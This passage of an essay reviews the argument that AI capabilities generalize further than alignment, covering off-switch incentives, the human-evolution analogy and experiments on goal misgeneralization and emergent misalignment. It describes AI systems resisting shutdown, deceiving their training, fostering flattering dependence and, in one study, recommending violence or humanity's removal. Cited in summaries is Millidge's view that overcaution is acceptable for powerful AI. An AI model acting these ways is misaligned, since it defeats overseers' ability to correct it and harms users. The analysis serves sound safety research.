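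The author compares this with an AI whose developers tried to teach it to value niceness. Raters sometimes rewarded flattery, so the AI learned to value things that seem nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it noticed this about itself, it might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the niceness or merge the two into a new trait. It would judge these options by its current values, and it would get no evidence, comparable to a bridge collapsing, that those values are wrong.

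On this account, an AI tends to repair small flaws in its capabilities but not in its values. That difference gives "further" a clear meaning, since skills can carry over to new situations even when training instilled them imperfectly. The argument most directly supports the acquisition reading, but it also explains why the gap between capabilities and alignment could widen later without the AI losing any good values it had.

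The author anticipates the reply that an AI might want to have the values its trainers intended, and could then check its values by asking people. The author accepts this, but points out that developers first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. Even so, the reply makes the task smaller, because developers would need to instil only this one desire reasonably well, and the AI could use it to improve its other values. Capabilities need a similar start, since a model that reasons badly enough will not find its own mistakes. But nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to correct its arithmetic, while only a few goals give it a reason to correct its values. Asking people may also fail to expose a flaw, since users who depend on a flattering AI may well say they enjoy depending on it.

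The logarithm is also a favourable example, because the mistake has visible results. An investor can hold a wrong theory of the stock market for decades because luck hides the mistake. Where results are slow or ambiguous, feedback may correct capabilities about as poorly as it corrects values. So the argument is strongest for fields like programming and engineering, and much weaker for fields like political judgement.

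### The conflict between capability and corrigibility

The arguments so far are about whether an AI acquires the right values. Kumar's fourth argument is that a restraint that had worked might stop working, because effective planning conflicts with corrigibility, as Yudkowsky had described to Shah.

Some invented numbers show why the conflict is hard to avoid. An AI values finishing its plan at 100 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 10% chance that its developers will shut it down. If it leaves the off switch alone, it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch, it expects 100, so it has a reason worth 10 points to disable it. The developers could try to compensate the AI for a shutdown with a value c, so that leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 0.1c:

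- If c is below 100, the AI still does better by disabling the switch.
- If c is above 100, the AI does better if someone shuts it down, and has a reason to bring that about.
- If c is exactly 100, the AI is indifferent. It won't touch the switch, but it also won't spend a single point on repairing the switch if it breaks.

A weak AI has the same 10-point reason to disable the switch but cannot do it, so it will look corrigible until it becomes capable enough to act. This argument fits the transition reading better than the arguments about simplicity or feedback do.

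The result depends on what the AI wants, though. Suppose it expects its developers to shut it down only when the plan has gone wrong, and it values finishing the plan in those cases at −100. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, while leaving it alone is still worth 90. This AI leaves the switch alone without any compensation because it shares its developers' goals and trusts their judgement. That is reassuring only if training gave it goals close to the intended ones. Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility as protection in case training failed to do so, and an AI with the wrong goals would still value finishing the plan at 100 when its developers tried to shut it down.

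Kumar listed two replies, both of which question whether real AI will resemble the planner in this example. First, ideal planning takes far too much computation, so any AI that people can build will think in some other way, perhaps without clearly separate goals and abilities. Second, capability may not require strong goals. Most people care about many things and don't try to reshape the world around one of them, and an AI that only simulates physics or designs chips might not need goals in the relevant sense at all. An AI could also be brilliant at research because it can pursue a goal, without habitually pursuing one at any cost.

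These replies weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Developers already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, so narrow tools will not be the only kind of AI. An agent also does not have to be an ideal planner to notice that someone is about to interrupt its task. Whether it would try to prevent the interruption depends on the particular agent and its training.

### Effort and timing

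Two of the arguments on Kumar's list are about the people who build AI. The first is that companies will put much more work into capabilities than into alignment, because capabilities are more profitable at first and data about the world are cheaper and more plentiful than data about human preferences. This is a reasonable prediction, but if it is the main reason for the claim, more money and better incentives for alignment work could make the claim false.

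The other is that alignment techniques will be shallow, since developers lack a good theory of alignment and have no strong AI to practise on. If general reasoning improves enough to make an AI suddenly better at biology or psychology, the same improvement will probably make the AI better at understanding and deceiving its own training process. The techniques would then be most likely to fail just as the AI became more capable.

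Kumar replied that companies will already have pushed hard on every economically important skill, so no large untapped gains should remain for a sudden jump. Developers could then test each technique on an AI slightly weaker than the next one and improve it as they went. This is a good answer to the transition reading if progress is smooth in the skills that matter. It helps less against the acquisition reading, because small steps give developers more chances to find a wrong goal, but they still need a way to recognize one.

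### Millidge's case for the reverse claim

Most of the replies on Kumar's list try to show that alignment can keep up with capabilities, but Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that it should be ahead. He started from a conjecture in a paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first model. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. Millidge noticed that this was the opposite of the slogan and gave five reasons to think it was true more broadly.

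His first reason is that reward models are easy to build. Developers often make one by adding a small network, sometimes a single layer, to a large model that already understands language, and this has never taken much of their effort. Language models also seem to judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do, as one would expect, since so much of their training data consists of people making such judgements.

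This is good evidence for the pointer reply, since the added part can be small only because the large model underneath already contains most of what it needs. But a reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and it inherits their mistakes. It is also usually given only the text of an answer, so it can miss a convincing lie, because honesty depends on whether the text matches what the AI believes.

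Millidge also argues that uncertainty is less of a problem for values than for capabilities. If an AI is unsure whether an outcome would be good, it can assume that it would be bad and avoid it. This makes the AI overcautious, but that seems acceptable for a very powerful AI. An AI that is unsure how to achieve something can't rely on a similar rule, because it has to explore and guard against the right surprises to succeed. However, the rule for values requires the AI to know when it is unsure, and an AI that had confidently learned to please its raters would see no reason for caution.

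His third reason comes from computer science, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, for example, while solving it may take an hour. For a large class of problems, computer scientists strongly believe that this gap is real but have not proved it. Millidge thinks that alignment is more like checking and capability is more like finding, because it is fairly easy to tell whether an imagined situation would be good and much harder to bring it about. One critic accepted that checking is easier in general but thought that Millidge needed much more argument to get from there to his conclusion.

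The critic has a point. A finished sudoku has nothing hidden in it, and neither does an imagined situation if the description is complete. But someone checking a plan for a new drug factory has to work out its consequences before judging whether they would be good, and working out consequences is a capability. If a much more capable AI wrote the plan, the checker may miss the step that matters, so Wentworth's doubts about feedback fully apply here.

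Millidge's other two reasons concern people. He thinks that nearly all human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Many more people criticize how things are than manage to improve them, and he takes this as a sign that judging is the easier skill. He adds that judgement develops earlier, since young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

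The examples are realistic, but they show that a person's own wants generalize well, whereas alignment requires an AI to want what somebody else wants. A two-year-old can easily tell whether it is getting what it wants, but often cares little about what its parents want. The observation about human problems also doesn't account for cases like slavery, which was defended for centuries by many people who had clear wishes and the power to carry them out.

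All five reasons reflect a general view that values are fairly simple to compute and that people write about them constantly, so a model learns them mostly as a by-product of learning to predict text. On this view, acting effectively over long periods in a messy world is harder, and Millidge cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence. Agents have become far more capable since he wrote in May 2024. Their progress weakens this evidence, because the skill he considered hard has turned out to be learnable fairly quickly, but it does not show that values are harder to learn.

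Millidge presented his arguments as a case against the transition reading, the idea that an AI that starts out aligned will end up pursuing a poor substitute as it improves. But most of them are about how easily an AI can learn to judge what is good. He summarized his view by saying that an AI "unable to understand our values" as it grows more capable seems increasingly unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with that, since the systems in Soares's OpenMind story understood moral questions perfectly well.

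Millidge acknowledged that people would still have to decide which values to give an AI. He thought it trivial to make an AI pursue a chosen goal if it plans by explicitly predicting the results of its actions, but he did not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an AI that acts from trained habit. He also warned that an AI that optimizes hard against a reward model can find answers that score well but are bad, particularly when the reward model is much weaker than the AI.

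These caveats matter a great deal for the acquisition reading because they concern how an AI comes to act on values it already understands. A later defender of Millidge's view addressed this step by saying that data shape what a model tries to do as well as what it knows. The defender also suggested that developers could use synthetic data to instil good values early in training, before a model has learned to deceive. This is a reason for hope that the original argument lacked, but it depends on the early values surviving everything the model learns afterwards.

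### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

In his January 2025 post, Byrnes used differences in autonomy and supervision to explain how informed people could believe either the claim or its reverse. He used "autonomy" mainly to mean how far an AI learns on its own.

Byrnes described this kind of learning as a loop in which a learner produces new ideas, selects the ones that hold up, and builds further ideas on them. Mathematicians who shut themselves in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. The chess program AlphaZero improved in a similar way by playing against itself, because the rules of chess determine who has won. In mathematics, software can check whether a proof is valid. Moral philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no comparable check, so people have to rely on what he calls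 discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else.

When he wrote, Byrnes believed that publicly available models did not have the whole loop to any significant degree. They could produce ideas and often judge them, but they could not permanently discard bad ideas and build on good ones unless developers retrained them. He also noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since proved several, but proof checkers can supply the judgement most easily in mathematics, so these results reveal less about fields without such checkers.

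The claim is most plausible for an AI that runs the whole loop. Each discovery gives it new options and new ways of thinking, so it keeps putting itself in situations unlike its training, and its values have to hold up in all of them. Byrnes compares this to the way a person's goals can change over decades. He doubts that tests before release could make anyone very confident in such an AI, because an AI could not serve as a company's chief executive unless it kept working out new things in areas that nobody had predicted.

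Byrnes also thinks the reverse claim has a good argument behind it. People can have firm preferences about things that nobody knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is certainly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about actions far beyond its present abilities, and where the AI is unsure, it can ask someone or act cautiously. This works best when people follow what the AI is doing and can give it feedback on each new possibility as it appears.

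Byrnes then considered several reasons for optimism about an AI with the full loop. One is that people could stay involved at nearly every step, as they usually did with the models of early 2025. He was happy with that arrangement but did not expect it to last. It also limits how much the AI can do. Some researchers hope that AI will speed up alignment research tenfold. Byrnes thinks an AI capable of that would already need the full loop, so people would have to trust it before it had solved alignment.

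Another approach is to let the AI learn by itself and expect its good motives to last, so that it uses its creativity on the task, such as redesigning a protein, and not on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares had argued elsewhere that this kind of learning requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which would lead it to reconsider its goals too. Byrnes was not sure he agreed. He thought the approach was neither fine by default nor doomed, and wanted to know how the AI worked and how its developers had trained it before deciding. He also hoped that better tools for inspecting and supervising AI would help, but was not confident they would be enough.

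Byrnes's other worry was that obedience might not be enough. He considers some government-funded research on dangerous viruses far too risky for its benefits, and an AI that only follows human preferences would not stop it. An AI that tried to change people's minds would need good judgement of its own, so the argument that it can safely rely on human preferences would no longer apply. This is a serious concern about what aligned AI could achieve, but it is separate from whether alignment generalizes, because an AI could follow its instructions faithfully in every new situation and still help people do something foolish.

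One reader offered a different explanation of why both sides seem right, arguing that goals made of abstract concepts carry over to new situations better than goals that depend on particular sensations. Thoughtful adults who care about human flourishing can apply that idea to inventions their ancestors never imagined, while a taste for sugar misleads people once ice cream exists. The reader therefore hoped developers could make an AI care directly about a concept it had already learned. But the reader thought ordinary training was extremely unlikely to produce good goals by default, and expected any goals developers deliberately added to mix or compete with those that training had produced by accident.

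Byrnes's account explains a good deal of the disagreement, because the reverse claim can apply to a closely supervised assistant and the original claim to an AI that learns by itself for years. It doesn't settle how well alignment would hold up in the second kind of AI, and Byrnes insisted that nobody could find out by observing the models of early 2025. A commenter who expected gradual progress replied that a sharp left turn without any warning would be surprising. Byrnes answered that the change did not have to happen overnight, and that it was not mainly a matter of larger models or more computing power. He pointed out that people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with much the same brains.

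## Human evolution as evidence

Byrnes's comparison of stone tools with nuclear weapons comes from an older argument that humans are an example of capabilities generalizing further than alignment. In this argument, natural selection corresponds to the training process and humans to the AI.

The argument uses the biological concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, both by having offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece or nephew carries a quarter of an aunt's or uncle's. If someone has two children and their help lets a sister raise two extra children, they pass on the equivalent of 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5 full sets of their genes.

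The analogy then runs as follows:

1. Over millions of years, genes that raised fitness became more common, and this eventually produced brains capable of general reasoning.
2. Those brains also had desires, such as for sex and sweet food, that usually led to high fitness in the conditions of the time. They had no desire for fitness itself.
3. The ability to reason carried over to medicine and Moon landings, although natural selection had never favoured anyone for being good at either.
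4. The desires stayed much the same, but stopped tracking fitness once people had changed their surroundings. The standard example is contraception, which lets people have sex without having children.
5. An AI that behaves well in training might likewise have desires that only happen to produce good behaviour there, and act on them differently once it is more capable.

Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example long before the sharp left turn had a name. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he pointed out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, he wrote that ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find, so a taste that once kept people alive can now harm them. Soares made the analogy central to his 2022 post. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about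 the argument, describes human evolution as the only case we have of a process creating general intelligence.

People never wanted genetic fitness, so technology did not remove that desire. It only gave them more ways to act on the desires they already had. The analogy therefore supports the acquisition reading more directly than the transition reading, though its defenders mostly use it to argue for a sharp left turn.

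### Pope's objection from culture

Pope attributes the speed of human progress to culture. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Humans preserve some of what they learn by teaching their children. Pope estimates that a brain adjusting itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

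AI developers do not throw away learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them. Pope concludes that AI has no comparable store of wasted learning to suddenly tap, so the human jump is no reason to expect one in AI. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn only not to do the same.

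Pope expected alignment to mostly survive even if AI speeds up its own progress by doing AI research or gathering its own training data. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and did not expect any advance to catastrophically interfere with any technique. He was more worried about AI choosing its own data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture.

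A reader replied that humans had at least two jumps. Culture may explain the first, when modern humans pulled ahead of their relatives, but humans already had culture when farming societies pulled ahead of everyone else. The reader suspected that the second jump had more to do with intelligence in general, in which case AI might have one too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same. Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), called part of Pope's post misleading about evolutionary history. Byrnes thought Pope had explained how people pass on ideas but not how they pick the good ones and build on them, which people still do.

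I think Pope is right that the speed of human progress is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress. The other half of the analogy is that human values are nearly unrelated to fitness. Pope accepts this, but argues that it is no evidence about AI either. Modern people learned their values in modern conditions, rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to a city, so in his terms they are a separate training run.

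This is a good point about people born into the modern world, but it is a poor fit for the millions of women who grew up before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 and began taking it as adults. Pope could answer that brains never stop learning, so these women were still in training. But an AI that keeps learning after its release would also still be in training, and that is the kind of AI that worries Byrnes most.

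Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a related objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an organism learns in its lifetime, whereas AI training directly adjusts every number in the model. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, and say that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will reliably come to agree.

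The difference in control considerably weakens the evolution analogy. The example is less reassuring, because medieval Christian Europe came fairly close to such a culture, and its merchants found ways to disguise interest as currency exchange fees. Children's brains also evolved to pick up the values of the people around them, and an AI model might not have anything similar.

### Whether natural selection had a target

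Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argued that fitness was never the target, contrary to the analogy's description of people as having missed it. In his example, a person breeds moths for their light colour, and the moths have a gene with a light version and a dark version. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. On his figures, each light copy leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

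Those two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions. They measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths, but the breeder wanted light moths, not fitness. Fitness is a name for whatever traits succeed in the conditions at the time. In the wild, dark moths gained an advantage when factory soot made them harder for birds to see, and light moths regained it when the air cleared.

Biologists and philosophers have made similar points. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness can measure the intensity of selection. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual as maximising*, describes doubts about whether natural selection maximises anything.

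Sotala thought selection had favoured many separate desires, including the desires to have children, protect them and make art, and that people still have all of them. Limiting family size was also not new. Researchers recorded 54 cases of infanticide in 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Sotala concluded that the human case was, if anything, weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was trained on.

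One commenter answered that selecting for fitness is the same process as selecting for whatever traits raise it, so evolution could not have selected for fitness "instead". Likewise, developers who reward good behaviour are rewarding whatever produces it, which may not be a desire to behave well. I find this a convincing reply to Sotala's point about targets. It doesn't answer Sotala's other point, that developers can keep rewarding the same thing for as long as they like, while natural selection favours thick fur in one climate and penalizes it in another.

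Another commenter, leogao, conceded that "fitness is the objective" was sloppy shorthand but thought the argument did not need it. People have always had curiosity, altruism and a fear of death. For most of history these motives eradicated no disease, and then in a very short time they led people to wipe out smallpox. An old desire can therefore produce completely new actions once somebody knows how to carry them out. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood the motive and might have cheered.

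The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument. In the weak version, an AI's behaviour may depart from what its developers intended by some unknown amount when conditions change. In the strong version, human history shows that it will depart catastrophically. Sotala accepted the weak version and had meant to attack only the strong one. Leogao thought the weak version was enough for a sharp left turn. They agreed on nearly everything about moths and foragers but still disagreed about how large a departure to expect from an AI.

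### Whether humans are a success story

Jacob Cannell went further than Sotala in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He accepted reproduction as the measure and argued that people do extremely well on it, with a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. That figure is about right, since there are around eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He argued that if intelligence tended to destroy alignment with evolution, a newly intelligent species should have dwindled, but ours grew.

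Critics responded by pointing to how little most people do to raise their fitness. One commented under Sotala's post that serial sperm donors can have hundreds of children with less effort than many people put into video games. Another reader estimated that shipping a donation costs about $125 and that the chance of pregnancy is about 10% per cycle, which comes to roughly $1,250 per pregnancy, often paid by the recipient. Yet hardly anybody becomes a serial donor. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, adding that sperm banks have to pay their donors, that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and that birth rates are falling.

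Cannell was not persuaded, because evolution works on populations and can succeed even if most individuals score badly. This is a fair defence of evolution, but it should not reassure AI developers. If one AI became far more powerful than all the others, it would not help that a different one had turned out well.

I think the best reply came from a commenter called dxu, who argued that people have remained reproductively successful because technology has so far given them few options that they prefer and that do nothing for their genes. Mind uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer, could change that. An uploaded person could keep everything they care about, including their children, without having any DNA. On this view, people still have children mainly because their capabilities are limited.

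Cannell answered that anyone who needs a future technology to make the point has conceded that history does not support it. He compared the dispute to guessing how the sequence 0, 1, 3, 7 continues, with himself proposing the obvious rule and dxu rejecting it based on a prediction that the next number would be 31. Dxu thought Cannell was in effect ruling out in advance any situation different enough to test the rule.

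Cannell and dxu are answering different questions. Cannell is right that the historical record contains no collapse, but dxu only has to show that success so far is weak evidence about what people would do with much greater powers. We can check part of dxu's argument now by asking whether people would mind giving up their genes if they lost nothing else.

Soares had asked almost exactly this a year earlier, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asked readers to imagine two offers. In the first, someone would replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. In the second, someone would kill them and use their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. A person who cared only about fitness would accept both. He also asked whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children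 switched from DNA to silicon.

These examples support his modest claim that people trade off fitness against other things. He distinguished it from a more controversial claim that the future would be bad if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. He based the second claim on the idea that small differences between two goals grow when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. Turner objected that this argument proves too much, since it would seem to make him dangerously misaligned with a copy of himself that differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month. Turner also pointed out that our ancestors' history fits "spread your DNA" and "spread your information in any form" equally well, so we cannot use it to determine whether uploading would be a failure.

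Soares agreed that evolution cannot want either one. He did not find this comforting, because a powerful AI might consider human wishes just as incoherent and go ahead with its own plans.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training for us to draw many detailed lessons from it. He instead tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. Ev gives them brains that learn and innate drives such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet things. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to find people playing video games, taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and arguing about astrology.

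| | Evolution analogy | Story of Ev | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what makes people | Natural selection, which has no intentions | A designer with a goal | Programmers |
| What corresponds to training | Selection over many generations | One person's lifetime of learning | Training the AI |
| What happens next | People transform their surroundings | The same, with Ev away for 100,000 years | The AI works out new things without close supervision |
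| Result | Desires no longer track fitness | The same, and Ev is surprised | The AI's aims surprise the programmers |

The story leaves out the parts of evolution that critics attacked. Ev has a real goal, so Sotala's objection no longer applies. She does not build people through generations of trial and error, so Pope's point about evolution throwing away what each generation learns doesn't apply either. Byrnes keeps the fact that people kept inventing things that changed their options, and that their drives led to new behavior each time. He says wasps and trees had never surprised Ev so much, and that they mostly went wrong when something outside them changed, such as the climate.

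Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised if people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, and that programmers may be surprised by their AIs too. Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on a goal that Byrnes would have to make up for her.

Ev had fewer advantages than AI developers do. She could not inspect people's thoughts, did not supervise them, and never got them to explicitly want fitness. Byrnes considers supervision the most important of these differences. One reader added that Ev gave people a few crude drives, whereas AI models learn what people want from millions of anecdotes, court judgments and works of philosophy. Byrnes again replied that evidence from models that do not yet learn on their own cannot settle the question.

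The story makes the argument clearer but adds no evidence, because every fact in it was already part of the evolution analogy.

### What a single case can show

Suppose you have no idea how often a process like natural selection fails to give an intelligent product the intended aim, and consider every frequency equally likely. Before seeing any cases, you would put the chance of failure at 1/2. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance after some cases as

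(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

After one failure in one case, the formula gives 2/3. That is a modest change, and it assumes that AI training is the same kind of process as evolution, which Pope denies. If you agree with Cannell that humans are a success, the formula gives 1/3. So the direction of the evidence depends on whether you count humans as a failure or a success, and its strength depends on how similar you think evolution and AI training are.

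On the acquisition reading, human evolution shows that selection on a single measure can produce general intelligence without producing any desire for that measure. One case cannot show that this is the usual result, and there is reason to doubt that it carries over to language models. Our ancestors could not have wanted inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has plenty of concepts for what people want before developers start training it to behave well. This difference matters even more on the difficulty reading, for which human evolution is close to irrelevant.

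On the robustness reading, human evolution supports the claim only if people had the intended values and then lost them. People never valued fitness, so they could not have lost that value. If the intended value was caring for one's children, as Sotala suggests, people have kept it through farming, cities and the internet, which is mild evidence against the claim.

The transition reading has some support, because human behaviour did drift away from fitness as technology improved. But the drift took a long time to show. Yudkowsky himself noted in his 2022 list that farming did not immediately break the connection between behaviour and fitness, and birth rates fell below replacement in most countries only recently.

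Other cases would help, but good ones are hard to find. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) points out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, but these have no general intelligence to compare. Some critics prefer the analogy of animal breeding, since a breeder can stick to a goal. People carefully bred to be friendly and obedient would probably stay that way across the ordinary range of human situations. It is much less clear whether they would if their abilities grew far beyond that range.

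### How much anyone's view depends on evolution

The participants agree about most of the biology. Pope and Soares both think human values and fitness have almost nothing to do with each other. Leogao accepted most of Sotala's facts and said that describing fitness as an objective was not a crux. When someone corrected Yudkowsky on a detail about why people like the foods they do, he wrote "Point conceded" and added that the analogy still held and had, if anything, become more meaningful.

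People who stop relying on the analogy do not seem to change their conclusions much. Byrnes gave up the usual version and stayed mostly pessimistic. Sotala, who argued that it supported the opposite conclusion, still thought there were more direct arguments for worrying about AI. So evolution is not a crux for most of these writers, who use it to illustrate a view they hold for other reasons. Cannell may be an exception, since he treats human success as real evidence that alignment can work. The analogy may also matter more to readers who meet it before any other argument. Pope said it was the usual justification for the claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on it in their book for the general public.

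*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent critique, argues that there is less need for any analogy now that researchers can study AI models directly. It argues that even poor evidence from those models is much better than evidence from human evolution.

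## Experiments and observations of AI models

A fair test of the claim would put a model in unfamiliar situations and measure how much of its skill and how much of its good behaviour it kept. Few experiments measure both thoroughly. Most measure behaviour in detail and check skills mainly to make sure that a misbehaving model was not just confused.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The first clear demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go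 right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, CoinRun agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a few examples that separate two goals matter more than any number of examples that don't. CoinRun supports the acquisition reading, because the original agent never learned to pursue the coin, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would later lose a good goal it had learned.

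In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the goals of such agents in more detail. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then retrained most of them to reach a different one. Afterwards, they let every agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. The agents' choices followed a consistent ranking, although nothing in training had rewarded one. A single score per object correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

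Preferences from the earlier stage of training also survived the later stage. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to instil good values early, but a bad early goal would presumably last just as well. These were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and they had no concept of what their designers intended.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Language models do have such concepts. In the best-known experiment on them, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless. They used 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and others argued for getting rid of humanity.

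The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, nor did a version trained on secure code or one trained on flawed code that users had requested for a security class. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour and skills in the same models. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice, leaving out any question from the same field as the training data. They report the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model misbehaves in 60% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the reported rise is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. They measured skills with tests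 of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Rise in bad behaviour (1 = worst possible) | Change in skill, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

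In most of these models, behaviour got clearly worse while skills hardly changed on average. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no rise in bad behaviour, so the bad answers were responsible. Skills still suffered in ways the averages don't show. Every model gave more rambling or confused answers, and Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be near zero only because the training method reached less of that model's unusual network.

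This looks like good evidence for the robustness reading, but the comparison is uneven. The training data pushed directly against good behaviour, while most of the datasets did not push as hard against the tested skills. A fairer experiment would train against a skill just as narrowly and measure how far the damage spread.

In a toy experiment from *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a small language model an arbitrary rule for colouring points, which depended partly on a trigger word. The model learned the rule perfectly. They then swapped two of the colours, but only for trigger words about positive emotions. The model learned the swap, but its accuracy for every other category of trigger word dropped to zero. Since the rule had nothing to do with values, some of what happens in emergent misalignment may be an ordinary side effect of narrow training, with good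 behaviour suffering because it is what the training targets.

The damage is also uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked misaligned models 822 questions adapted from real chats. Before the harmful training, they had measured how close each question was to the training data in the model's internal activity. Answers tended to be less harmful when the question was farther from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 and used the network layer that gave the best result. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

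The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

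If bad behaviour fades with distance from the training data, good behaviour learned in the same way might fade too. That would support the robustness reading for the unfamiliar situations that people worry about. But when the bad behaviour faded in these experiments, the models returned to the reasonably good behaviour they had learned earlier.

### Whether good values spread too

People who accept the claim can point out that a few thousand examples were enough to undo a large company's safety training. People who reject it can reply that nobody trained GPT-4o to recommend violence, and that it did so after training on insecure code because it had learned to associate the two. A model with such a general concept of bad conduct presumably has one of good conduct too, so a little good training in one field might improve its behaviour in many others.

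In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to handle one kind of harmful request well makes it safer on others. They took copies of Mistral-7B, a small model trained only to be helpful, and trained each on 500 helpful answers and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The copies became safer than the original across the range of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. They also improved on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from the training data. For instance, the researchers had filtered everything about weapons out of the harassment examples.

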